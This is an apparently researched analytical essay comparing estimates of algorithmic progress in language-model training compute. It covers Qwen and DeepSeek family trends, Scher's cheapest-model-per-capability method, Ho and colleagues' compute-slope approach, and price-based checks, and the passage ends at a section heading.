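Lifland's premise holds up well for September 2023. Falcon-180B scored about the same as Qwen-14B but used 15 times as much compute. Among earlier models in the dataset with compute estimates, none matched Qwen-14B using less compute. The main doubt is Mistral 7B, which has no compute estimate.

The premise is weaker for 2024. Qwen2-72B was clearly more efficient than Meta's Llama 3-70B, which used 2.6 times as much compute and scored almost 3 points lower. But DeepSeek-V2, from another Chinese developer, had nearly matched Qwen2-72B a month earlier with a third of the compute. By September, Qwen2.5-72B was further behind, with a gap to DeepSeek-V2 of between 2.5 and 3.9, depending on which Llama generation is used for the conversion.

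Qwen is even further behind when compared with Microsoft's Phi models. Phi-3-small, released in April 2024, scored 121.6 with only 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Compared with that model, Qwen2-72B had a gap of about 7 and Qwen2.5-72B a gap of about 9. Mertens and colleagues similarly estimate that Microsoft is more than eight times ahead of Qwen. Qwen's distance from the frontier in 2024 therefore depends on whether we count models trained on synthetic text, whose full compute use is hidden.

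Neither dataset has a capability score for Qwen1.5, the generation where Lifland's seven-month comparisons probably begin. We can't use them to check how far behind Qwen1.5 was, so we can't tell whether the rapid improvement between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 was new progress or catching up.

### What the capability scores imply about Qwen's rate

We can also estimate Qwen's rate of progress directly from these scores by subtracting the points that extra compute would have added. The columns give the yearly rate if ten times as much compute adds 9, 12 or 15 points.

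| Period | 9 points | 12 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B to Qwen2.5-72B, 12 months | 2.2× | 0.75× | 0.4× |
| Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-235B, 7 months | 195× | 64× | 33× |
| Qwen-14B to Qwen3-235B, 19 months | 12× | 4.0× | 2.1× |

Over the full 19 months, the middle estimate matches Lifland's 4×. This gives his figure some support, but the agreement may be luck. There was little or no visible progress in the first year, then implausibly fast progress over the next seven months.

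Changes in the gap explain part of this. Qwen's gap grew from about 1 to 3.3 during the first period, and correcting for that raises the middle estimate from 0.75× to about 2.5× a year. In the second period the gap shrank to 1.4, which raised the measured rate. The full period is less affected because Qwen was fairly close to the visible frontier at both ends.

Lifland's comparisons of models with similar compute are better in one respect, because they don't depend on how we adjust for a thirtyfold rise in compute. The two approaches agree about the last three months of the first period. Qwen2.5-72B scored 3.7 points more than Qwen2-72B with 2.6 times the compute, and even at the lowest conversion, the extra compute accounts for the whole gain.

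Qwen3 adds further problems because Alibaba used distillation and the compute estimates cover little of the later training that teaches a model to reason. In July 2025 Alibaba released two updates of the 235-billion-parameter model with the same estimated compute. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. By the middle conversion, that difference corresponds to a threefold increase in compute.

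### How other families compare

The next table applies the same tests to other families. It includes only models with both a compute estimate and a capability score, and excludes specialised coding models. The gaps use the 12-point conversion and exclude comparisons with Phi.

| Family | Usable models | Period | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8 | Sep 2023 – Sep 2025 | 1 to 3.3 for the five releases tested |
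| Llama | 16 | Feb 2023 – Apr 2025 | from about 12 in early 2024 to 1.5 in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | May 2024 – Apr 2026 | 1 to 1.6 for the main releases |
| Gemma | 5 | Feb 2024 – Mar 2025 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| OLMo | 0 | – | unknown |
| GPT | 6 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 1 for GPT-4, about 100 for GPT-4.5 |

**Llama** has the most usable models, and Meta has trained several sizes in most generations. But its distance from the frontier changed too much for it to qualify. DeepSeek-V2 came out three weeks after Llama 3-70B and scored 2 points higher with an eighth of the compute, which puts the Llama model behind by a factor of about 12 in compute. A year later, Llama 4 Maverick was within a factor of about 1.5 of DeepSeek's latest standard model.

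Comparing those two Llama models gives a rate of 30× a year. Correcting for the change in the gap lowers the rate to about 3.5× a year, because most of the apparent progress was Meta catching up.

In response to MIRI's estimate, Shah complained that Meta had used a lot of compute to make up for a weak training recipe. Llama 3.1-405B is further evidence for this, because Qwen2.5-72B, released two months later, matched its score with a fifth of the compute.

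**DeepSeek** now meets Lifland's criteria better than Qwen does. Its main releases were all close to the best non-Phi models with public compute estimates. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 each had a gap of about 2.5 to the Phi model at the time, and a constant gap cancels out when measuring progress. The series also continues into 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 149.2.

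From DeepSeek-V2 to V4-Pro, almost two years apart, the rate is 3.5× a year with the middle conversion and between 2.2× and 7.8× with the others. The middle estimate is close to Qwen's 4×, even though the two periods only partly overlap. This makes it less likely that Qwen's figure simply reflects Alibaba catching up.

DeepSeek usually trains one main model at a time, so the effect of compute has to be estimated from another family. Most of the nine models are also successive updates to DeepSeek-V3, so they are far from independent. When Lifland wrote his notes in May 2025, the series was only a year old and Qwen was the more natural choice.

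**Gemma**, Google's family of open models, has too few releases for a reliable trend, but it has one well-matched pair. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the same size and used almost the same compute, 2.1 and 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer model scored 8.4 points higher after nine months, a rate of about 8× a year. Over the same months, Gemma's gap to DeepSeek's standard model fell from about 3.2 to 1.1, and correcting for that lowers the rate to about 2×. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026 without a compute estimate.

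**OLMo**, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that a family needs more than public training compute figures to qualify. The dataset includes only one OLMo model, which has a confident compute estimate but no capability score, so we can't place it relative to the frontier.

**The GPT line** has the opposite problem. OpenAI's models have plenty of scores, but most have no compute estimate, and the few with estimates vary greatly in efficiency. GPT-4 was the first model to reach its level, so its gap at release was 1 by definition. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Four weeks later, DeepSeek's updated V3 scored 137.1 with less than a hundredth of that compute. GPT-4.5 may have strengths that the index misses, but a trend that starts or ends with it would be a very poor measure of algorithmic progress.

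### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are a much more useful pair. In Ho's survey for Epoch AI, they gave an estimate of 2× to 5× a year. The Epoch AI dataset lists training compute of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 5.5 × 10²³ for gpt-oss-20b, so the newer model used about 1.8 times as much. Correcting for this difference would lower the yearly rate by only about a tenth, because it is spread over five years.

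Both models were probably near the frontier. GPT-3 had no obvious rival in 2020. The newer model scored 136.8 on the capabilities index, about the same as DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, with a sixth of the compute. Its score is uncertain, though, with a 90% range from 127.5 to 139.4.

Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how much compute GPT-3's recipe would have needed to match the newer model on MMLU. A rate of 2× a year over the period implies that it would have needed nearly 40 times as much compute as the newer model, while 5× a year implies more than 4,000 times as much.

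The successive GPT models that Ho used also had better algorithms and data, so his method probably attributes to compute some gains that came from algorithms. That would make the 2× to 5× estimate too low. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b reasons before answering, unlike those models, and if OpenAI trained it on the outputs of larger models, its own training compute understates the compute needed to produce it.

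### Models with secret compute

The gaps above leave out most of the leading closed models, because their compute is secret. In the newer Epoch AI table, 13 reasoning models took the lead on the capabilities index between September 2024 and June 2026. Of these, only GPT-5 has a compute estimate in the other dataset, and Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

The smaller closed models matter more for judging efficiency. GPT-4o mini came out six weeks after Qwen2-72B and scored 1.6 points higher. If OpenAI used as much compute as Alibaba, Qwen2-72B was behind in compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.4, but if OpenAI used a tenth as much, the factor was about 14. We can't tell from public data which estimate is closer to the truth.

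The same problem now affects Qwen, because the dataset has no compute estimate for any of its 2026 models. The largest open Qwen3.5 model has 17 billion active parameters, but we don't know how many tokens Alibaba trained it on. If it was 36 trillion, as for Qwen3, training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it was twice that many, training took twice the compute, and the implied compute saving over an older model would be half as large.

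The Qwen and DeepSeek results mainly describe progress among developers who publish enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. They support a rate of around 4× a year for that group, within a range of roughly 2× to 12×. The results apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only if those companies' lead in efficiency stayed about the same.

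## The case for taking the cheapest model at each capability level

Estimates from a single model family depend on how far its developer was from the efficiency frontier at the start and end of the period. Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis for MIRI avoids this dependence by ignoring families. For each capability level, Scher tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell. One way of averaging his results gives about 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, and another gives 16×.

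### How the calculation works

Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and corrected some entries. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index was a model's average score on ten benchmarks. His main results use only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely".

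For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, he listed every model that scored at least that much, in order of release. He kept the first model and each later one that had used less compute than every model before it. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. A slope of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, for example, means the compute needed falls by 10^1.2, or about 16×, each year.

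At a score of 45, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces it about a week later, and four more models follow, the last in September.

The table converts Scher's slopes to yearly factors. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates he found when he left out each model on the line in turn.

| Score | Period of the line | Models reaching the score | Models on the line | Yearly rate | Rate with one model left out |
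|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 80 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 67 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 57 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 51 | 8 | 8.6× | 7.8× to 33× |
| 25 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 39 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 31 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
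| 40 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 22 | 6 | 17× | 8.5× to 17,000× |
| 45 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 10 | 2 | 2.1× | – |
| 55 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 2 | 11× | – |
| 60 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 3 | 2 | 5.7× | – |

The median of Scher's slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Their weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×. Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving 5 to each of the two lowest scores, 8 or 9 to scores from 15 to 45, and 0 to the three highest, whose slopes are based on two models each.

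Most of the difference between the weighted mean and the median comes from two capability levels, the scores of 45 and 25. The weighted mean falls to about 25× a year without the score of 45, and to 17×, almost the same as the median, without both.

The extreme rates mostly come from short periods. At a score of 50, a saving of about 7% in five weeks becomes 2.1× when converted to a full year. At 45, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 330 in less than seven months, which becomes 30,000× a year.

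The twelve lines are also far from independent. GPT-4 is the first model on the first four lines, and the lines for scores from 30 to 50 all end with a model dated 10 September 2025, probably Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which came out that week. So even a method that ignores model families may depend heavily on one Qwen release.

Scher tried other selections of models, and most gave rates between 10× and 100× a year. His best guess for recent years and the year ahead is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. *The Closing Window* cites the 60× figure, which is three times his best guess.

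### Why ignore families?

Lifland wanted a family whose models were near the efficiency frontier at every release, which is hard to verify. Scher's selection guarantees this, at least among models with public compute estimates, because every model on one of his lines was the most efficient to have reached that line's score by its release date.

The method also doesn't need a value for the compute slope *k*, because it compares existing models that pass the same capability threshold. An error in *k* therefore can't change the result.

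This method also suits measuring catch-up progress, because developers trying to match last year's best model can use everything learned since, including training data generated by stronger models. Scher therefore sees no principled reason to leave out distilled models. Anyone asking how soon a smaller company could build a given model would also want to count them.

However, the results are less informative about progress at the frontier, where a laboratory trying to build the world's most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Scher doesn't claim to measure frontier progress.

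Ho and colleagues treated their similar calculation only as a sanity check. Scher replied that the check used more models than their main estimate did. That is a fair point about sample size, but a larger sample doesn't remove the biases of selecting the cheapest model.

### A check with two Qwen models

As a sanity check, Scher compared two Qwen models that he considered near the efficiency frontier at release, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer model, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

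He estimated 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the older model, after adding 10% to the usual compute estimate to cover later training. For the newer model, he estimated 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 11 times less. The models came out 7.5 months apart by his count, so the yearly rate is 11^(12/7.5), or about 46×. At 57× a year, an elevenfold saving would take 7.1 months, very close to the 7.5 months he observed.

The newer model also performed better when it reasoned before answering, so 46× is a lower limit for that version. Its extra reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, because Scher found that the two base models, before any training to reason or follow instructions, were very close in capability. But the newer model is more expensive to use. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. At the prices Scher thinks most realistic, that comes to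 about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

Lifland's estimate of 4× a year from the same family excludes Qwen3, but Scher's comparison depends on it. The two also cover different periods. Lifland's longest comparisons spanned seven months and probably ended with Qwen2.5, where Scher's begins.

If so, we can multiply each of Lifland's two seven-month gains, almost 4× and well over 2×, by Scher's elevenfold saving. This gives 22× to 44× over 14.5 months, or roughly 13× to 23× a year, which is close to Scher's median of 16×. For Qwen, then, whether we include the newest generation matters more than whether we follow a family or take the cheapest model.

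The choice of starting model also affects the estimate. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Qwen2.5-72B appeared to need about 3.3 times as much compute as the best recipe of its day to reach the same score. If Qwen3-30B-A3B was on the frontier, Alibaba closed that gap in 7.5 months, while the compute needed at the frontier fell by only about 7× a year. The estimate of the gap is rough, but it suggests that the close match with 57× is partly a coincidence.

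### When the first model is wasteful

Scher's method has a similar problem. The first model to reach a score always starts the trend line, however much compute its developer wasted. The next reasonably efficient model then appears to need far less compute, even if it uses methods that were already available when the first model was trained.

Grok 3, the first model on the line for a score of 45, is the clearest case in the main data. Because this line covers such a short period, a tenfold excess at the start could multiply the yearly rate by as much as 60 if we compared only the first and last models. Fitting a line through six models reduces the effect, but removing Grok 3 still lowers the rate from 30,000× to about 3,300× a year. Even the lower rate is far too high to describe steady progress.

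Grok 4 would have distorted the measured rates more, but Scher's main results leave it out because its compute estimate is less certain. When he included every model with an estimate, Grok 4 became the first to reach scores of 50, 55, 60 and 65, and the trend lines for those scores gave rates from about 100 million to 10¹⁶ times a year. GPT-5 matched those scores with less compute within about a month.

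The weighted mean fell only from 57× to 55×, because Scher gave those levels no weight, but the median rose from 16× to 70×. One unusual level has little effect on a median, but one unusual model can still shift it if several levels start with that model.

At low scores, the starting point is doubtful for another reason. The line for a score of 5 starts with GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3, but Scher couldn't use it because it has no compute estimate. Starting with GPT-4 should make progress at the lowest scores look too fast. But three of the four lines that start with GPT-4 have rates of 16× or less, so this problem did not produce the headline figure.

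After Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, Shah withdrew his claim that those two models were driving the results. Shah had also missed EXAONE 4.0, an influential model with only 1.2 billion parameters on the line for a score of 25. That line starts in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B.

Scher's results with one model left out are stronger evidence than that single rerun. At each score from 5 to 45, we can leave out the model whose removal lowers the rate most. With Scher's weights, the resulting rates still have a mean of about 22× a year and a median of about 9×, so one bad data point at each level doesn't explain why his estimates are so much higher than 3×.

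Shah had a broader objection, which the rerun did not settle. He thought it more informative to give separate rates for catching up with models such as Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither case. This seems right for predictions, since how quickly the cost of matching a new model will fall depends on how efficiently its developer trained it.

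Shah also thought that a method whose results ranged from 2× to 30,000× was plainly unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in the exact number, but pointed out that even the low end of his results was mostly above his previous estimate of 3×, and that only three of the twelve capability levels were below 10×. By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

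Scher and Shah still disagreed about reasoning models. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting and ignored the running cost, which he thinks is usually too small to matter for catastrophic risks. Shah thought the cost did matter for tasks that today's models can only just do.

### A minimum picks out errors and falls as the sample grows

Taking the model with the least training compute at each capability level also favors models whose compute has been underestimated. If Epoch AI's estimate for a model is ten times too low, that model may wrongly appear to have used the least compute and shift the trend line, whereas an estimate ten times too high usually has no effect, because other models have reached the same score with less. An early version of Scher's analysis found progress of about 200× a year because of wrong estimates for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B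 and Aya Expanse 8B. He investigated the models with the largest effects and corrected some figures, but smaller underestimates could easily remain.

Even with perfect estimates, the minimum tends to fall as more models come out. Suppose that algorithms do not improve at all. Models that reach a certain score vary in compute by a typical factor of 2, following a bell curve on a log scale. The cheapest of 3 such models will typically use about 0.56 times the average compute, and the cheapest of 30 about 0.24 times. If the number of models grows from 3 to 30 in two years, the minimum falls by a factor of 2.3, and an analyst would measure progress of about 1.5× a year. (This is an independent calculation, not one of Scher's.)

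The error grows quickly as the variation increases or the period shortens. With a typical factor of 4, the same growth in the sample would look like progress of 2.3× a year. With a factor of 2, growth from 1 model to 12 in seven months would look like about 7× a year. Scher's line for a score of 45 starts from one model and covers just under seven months, so this effect probably contributes to its rate, but it can explain at most a small part of the 30,000×.

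Rapid progress makes this bias smaller. When algorithms improve quickly, the cheapest model is almost always a recent release, because a two-year-old model has almost no chance of beating the new ones. If about the same number of models come out each year, the cheapest is always about equally far below the average, and that gap cancels out when years are compared. But each of Scher's lines starts with one model, so the early part of every line includes some of this bias.

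The real variation between developers is large, and Mertens and colleagues found that it is also large among models from a single developer. Over their sample period, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of as much as 8,000. Improvements shared by all developers accounted for a factor of only 7.5, and the rest came from advantages of particular developers and individual models.

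For catch-up, those advantages may be real. If one company has trained a small and very efficient model, at least that company can reach the capability with that little compute. But part of the 8,000-fold fall happened because more developers tried more recipes, and a future developer can't count on matching the best of dozens of results.

A growing sample is unlikely to explain all of Scher's result. Dividing his median of 16× a year by 1.5 leaves about 11×, and dividing it by 2.3 leaves 7×. Both are well above 3× and probably too low, because the calculation assumes that old models stay competitive.

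### The same choice in prices

Prices provide another test of how much the sample matters. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the price of running a model at a given level of performance had fallen since April 2024. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer.

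They then estimated how much the price of models with equal performance fell each year. Their main results use only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, so like Scher's lines, these results cover only the best models available.

They also made separate estimates for open models. Any company with suitable hardware can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A price cut on a closed model may only mean that the developer accepted a smaller profit. Finally, they divided by the improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

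The table shows the yearly rates after the hardware adjustment. GPQA Diamond covers science, and the mathematics test is modeled on a qualifying exam for the US olympiad.

| Sample | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, open and closed | 3.7× | 8.2× |
| Best open models | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All models, open and closed | 2.6× | 4.9× |
| All open models | 0.85× | 1.9× |

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3× a year comes from the second row. Including every open model would have turned the improvement on the science questions into a slight decline, although the 90% interval runs from 0.4× to 1.7×. They suggest that many developers had goals other than a low price on these tests, such as speed or skill at other tasks. Selecting the best models from a growing sample probably widens the difference too.

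The rate also varies with performance. Before the hardware adjustment, prices for models in the highest range of GPQA scores fell by 31× a year, while those in the lowest range fell by 1.7×. Scher's two most extreme rates were also at fairly high scores, but the rates he found don't rise steadily with capability.

Training compute can fall at a different rate from price. If training compute rises with the square of price, as in the estimate that Lifland set aside, a 3× annual fall in price would imply a 9× annual fall in training compute. That rule is even less reliable for models that reason at length. So the price results don't refute Scher's median, though he takes price trends as a small reason to expect a rate below the 20× to 60× range.

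### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher used his overall estimate to forecast the lowest training compute of any model that would reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026, and Shah replied with his own forecast. Both forecasts start from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and has a score of 65.9 and training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher's data.

| Forecaster | Predicted compute (FLOP) | 80% interval | Implied fall in one year |
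|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 12.7× |

Shah's figure is about the training compute of GPT-3. Scher was surprised at how close the two forecasts were, having thought Shah expected much slower progress. Shah's interval even excludes a 3× fall in the year, which Scher's includes. But Shah added that this target would tend to overstate what he considers catch-up progress.

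Neither forecast appears to have been resolved, and the original wording no longer works, partly because the starting score is probably wrong. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a score of 57, and the ten benchmark scores that LLMBase lists for it average 57.1. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) describes Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 67, as "clearly above" DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a phrase few people would use for a one-point lead.

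The likely explanation is a mix-up between two models with similar names. DeepSeek V3.2, without the "Exp", scored 66 on the index, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* gives its release date as 1 December 2025. If Scher's data combined the later model's score with the earlier model's date, the forecasts started two months too early. His weighted mean is unaffected, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was on the line only at scores with no weight.

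The index has also changed. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed another and changed the weights. On 4 September it released version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond because, it said, the best models had nearly mastered that test. Three days later it released version 4.3 and gave the two leading models 53. So three weeks before the deadline, no model had a score of 65 on the current version, however much compute it had used.

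The index's scale has moved a long way. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's weights have not changed since release, but its score fell from 57 to 32.9 in a copy of the index data on Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* page, and then to 25.4 on LLMBase.

One could still settle the forecasts by running the ten original tests on small models released before the deadline. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model a score of 144 on its capabilities index, so one could instead check whether any model had reached 144 with about 2 or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It is plausible that one had, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had already reached 136.8 with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in August 2025. But the most promising candidates include the small Qwen models of 2026, and Epoch AI's dataset has no compute estimates for those.

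## The case for using families only to measure the effect of compute

The main problem with following Qwen over time is that Alibaba's distance from the efficiency frontier may have changed between releases, and outsiders can't measure that change well. Ho, Denain and colleagues avoid this problem by using families only to estimate how much capability rises with compute. They compare models of different sizes from the same generation, then apply the result to models from every developer. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×.

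An inefficient model family can still be used to measure the effect of compute. If Meta used three times as much compute as necessary for every LLaMA model, each point on a plot of capability against log compute would move right by the same distance, and the slope of the line through the points would not change. The LLaMA models can therefore be used to estimate the slope even though Llama 3-70B was behind the frontier by a factor of about 12.

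### The two steps

The method uses the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is algorithmic quality. Ho and colleagues first plot capability against log compute for the models in one generation and fit a straight line, whose slope is *k*. Three generations had enough models, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Their average slope is 0.168.

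Next, subtracting 0.168 × log *F* from a model's capability score leaves its *b*. Ho and colleagues do this for every model with a compute estimate, and fit a trend to *b* among those that were at the capability frontier when they came out. They leave out distilled models, because the compute of the final training run understates the total compute behind them. Among the remaining frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly fall in compute is

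exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6×.

The recipe has to stay fixed in the first step because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. A line fitted through all released models is too steep because its slope includes some of the improvement that came from algorithms. When Ho and colleagues fitted such a line, *k* rose to 0.22 and the estimated rate fell to 2.7× a year. They also estimated the effects of compute and release date together in one regression, which gave about 20× a year and implies a *k* of only about 0.12.

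Two reasonable ways of pooling the models gave rates that differ by a factor of seven. Within a generation, compute is the only large difference between models.

Comparing successive generations within a family is a looser version of the same idea. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how his team reviewed changes in model design within families such as GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek. He thought this was as close as they could get to holding training data constant, since two LLaMA releases should have much more similar data than LLaMA and BERT. That is probably true, but the data can still change a lot between generations, as it did between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

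### Why a lower slope gives a faster rate

The next table shows what happens if we use each generation's own slope instead of the average. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Generation | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Rate among the most capable models | Rate among the models with the highest *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
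| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

These are not rates of progress for Meta. Each row uses a different Meta generation to estimate the effect of compute, and then measures progress among models from all developers. (The rounded figures for LLaMA 3.1 give 28× rather than 20×, but a *k* of 0.125 and a rise of 0.395 would give 24×, which is 20× to one significant figure.)

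A lower *k* raises the rate in two ways. If extra compute improves capability less, algorithms must account for more of the observed improvement, so *b* rises faster. Each point of *b* also corresponds to more compute, as in the earlier worked example.

Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. In their central estimate, they attribute 0.297 units of this to algorithms, which leaves 0.253 for compute. At a slope of 0.168, that corresponds to compute growth of exp(0.253 / 0.168), or 4.5× a year, the same figure that Lifland used. To show how strong the combined effect is, the table keeps both totals fixed and changes only *k*.

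| *k* | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 4.7× |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× |

This rough calculation nearly reproduces the published rates, so the choice of slope explains almost all of the difference between 4× and 20×. The intervals in the first table don't include uncertainty about that slope. They show how well a straight line fits *b* over time, and are calculated as if *k* were known exactly.

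### Twelve models or three slopes

Scher's objection about sample size, in his analysis for MIRI, applies mainly to the slope *k*, which depends on only twelve models. The second step uses many more models to search for the frontier, but that doesn't help much if the result depends mainly on *k*.

If anything, counting twelve models overstates the evidence, because the four models in a generation share a recipe, and anything unusual about that recipe affects the whole line. More realistically, Ho and colleagues have three estimates of *k*, all from one company.

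The three slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.042, so the standard error of their average is about 0.024. Moving *k* up or down by that much, while keeping total capability growth and compute growth the same, gives rates between about 4× and 10× a year. That range covers only one standard error in each direction, and three slopes are a weak basis for estimating the standard error.

More generations, preferably from other developers, would reduce the uncertainty. If ten generations varied as much as Meta's three, the standard error would fall to 0.013 and the range would narrow to between 4.6× and 7.8×. Adding models to the existing generations would help much less.

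When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, they could estimate a slope for one more generation, Qwen2.5, and it was 0.15. The average slope fell only to 0.1625, and the central estimate of progress was about 5× a year. Qwen's slope alone gave 8× a year among the most capable models and 10× among those with the highest *b*. Qwen's slope lies within the range of Meta's, which is mildly reassuring because the models come from different companies.

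That slope also affects the earlier estimate for Qwen. The middle estimate of 4× a year, from Qwen-14B to Qwen3-235B, assumed that ten times as much compute adds 12 points on Epoch AI's index. Qwen2.5's slope is about a tenth below the average for the three LLaMA generations. Lowering the 12 points by a tenth as well, which is well within the uncertainty of *k*, raises Qwen's rate over those 19 months from 4× to about 6× a year.

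### The low slope of LLaMA 3.1

Ho and colleagues can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low slope. As far as they know, Meta did not use distillation, which would be a natural explanation. Training the smaller models on the outputs of the largest one would make them score unusually well for their compute, which would flatten the line. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of this slope than of the others, but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

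Another possibility, which they don't discuss, is that Meta trained every size in a generation on the same number of tokens. Compute-optimal training gives larger models more data, so in that case the models would not lie on the optimal curve, and the slope through them could be misleading.

We can test this with the formula that DeepMind fitted when it developed Chinchilla. It divides a model's avoidable prediction error into a part that shrinks with the number of parameters, *N*, and a part that shrinks with the number of training tokens, *D*:

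avoidable error = 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

On the optimal curve, ten times as much compute reduces this error by 30%. The reduction is also 30% for a generation with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens for each size, roughly the scale of LLaMA 2. It is 33% for a generation with 8 to 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for each size, roughly the scale of LLaMA 3.1.

LLaMA 3.1 was trained on so much data that its smallest model is far from compute-optimal, while its largest is close to it. Moving up in size therefore brings an extra benefit, so if equal token counts explained the difference in slope, LLaMA 3.1 should have a slightly steeper slope than LLaMA 2. Its measured slope is 40% lower. Prediction error doesn't translate directly into benchmark scores, but the predicted difference is small and in the wrong direction, so equal token counts are probably not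 the explanation.

The relationship between capability and log compute may also not be a straight line, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. LLaMA 3.1's largest model used nearly fifty times as much compute as LLaMA 2's. If the line flattens at that scale, the low slope may be right for recent frontier models, which would mean progress has been closer to 20× a year than 6×. Qwen2.5 is weak evidence against this, because it covers part of the same range of compute and has a higher slope. Any distillation of its small models would have lowered its slope.

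### Which models to follow once the slope is known

Following the models with the highest *b*, rather than the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6× to about 9× a year, with a range from 3× to 40×.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 show how much *b* can differ between two models near the capability frontier. GPT-5 scored 0.14 units higher with around a fifth of the compute, so its *b* was higher by 0.14 + 0.168 × log 5, or 0.41. That is well over a year of progress at the central rate, and it means GPT-5's recipe was more than 11 times as compute-efficient.

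If the most capable models are less efficient than the best recipes by a constant factor, the measured rate doesn't fall, because the factor cancels out as it does in a single family. The difference between 6× and 9× arises only if that gap widened, in this case by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

The leading developers may really have become less efficient in this sense, because they competed by spending more on compute. But underestimated compute and a growing number of models can also raise the highest *b*, just as they can distort Scher's results. The size of the difference also depends on *k*. With LLaMA 2's slope, both samples give 4×.

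The sample of capable models is better suited to questions about what the leading laboratories will do next. Following the highest *b* makes more sense for catch-up progress, although this sample tends to select for errors. It also relies more heavily on the equation, because a small model with a high *b* is evidence only that its recipe works well at a small scale.

### Estimates that do not need a slope

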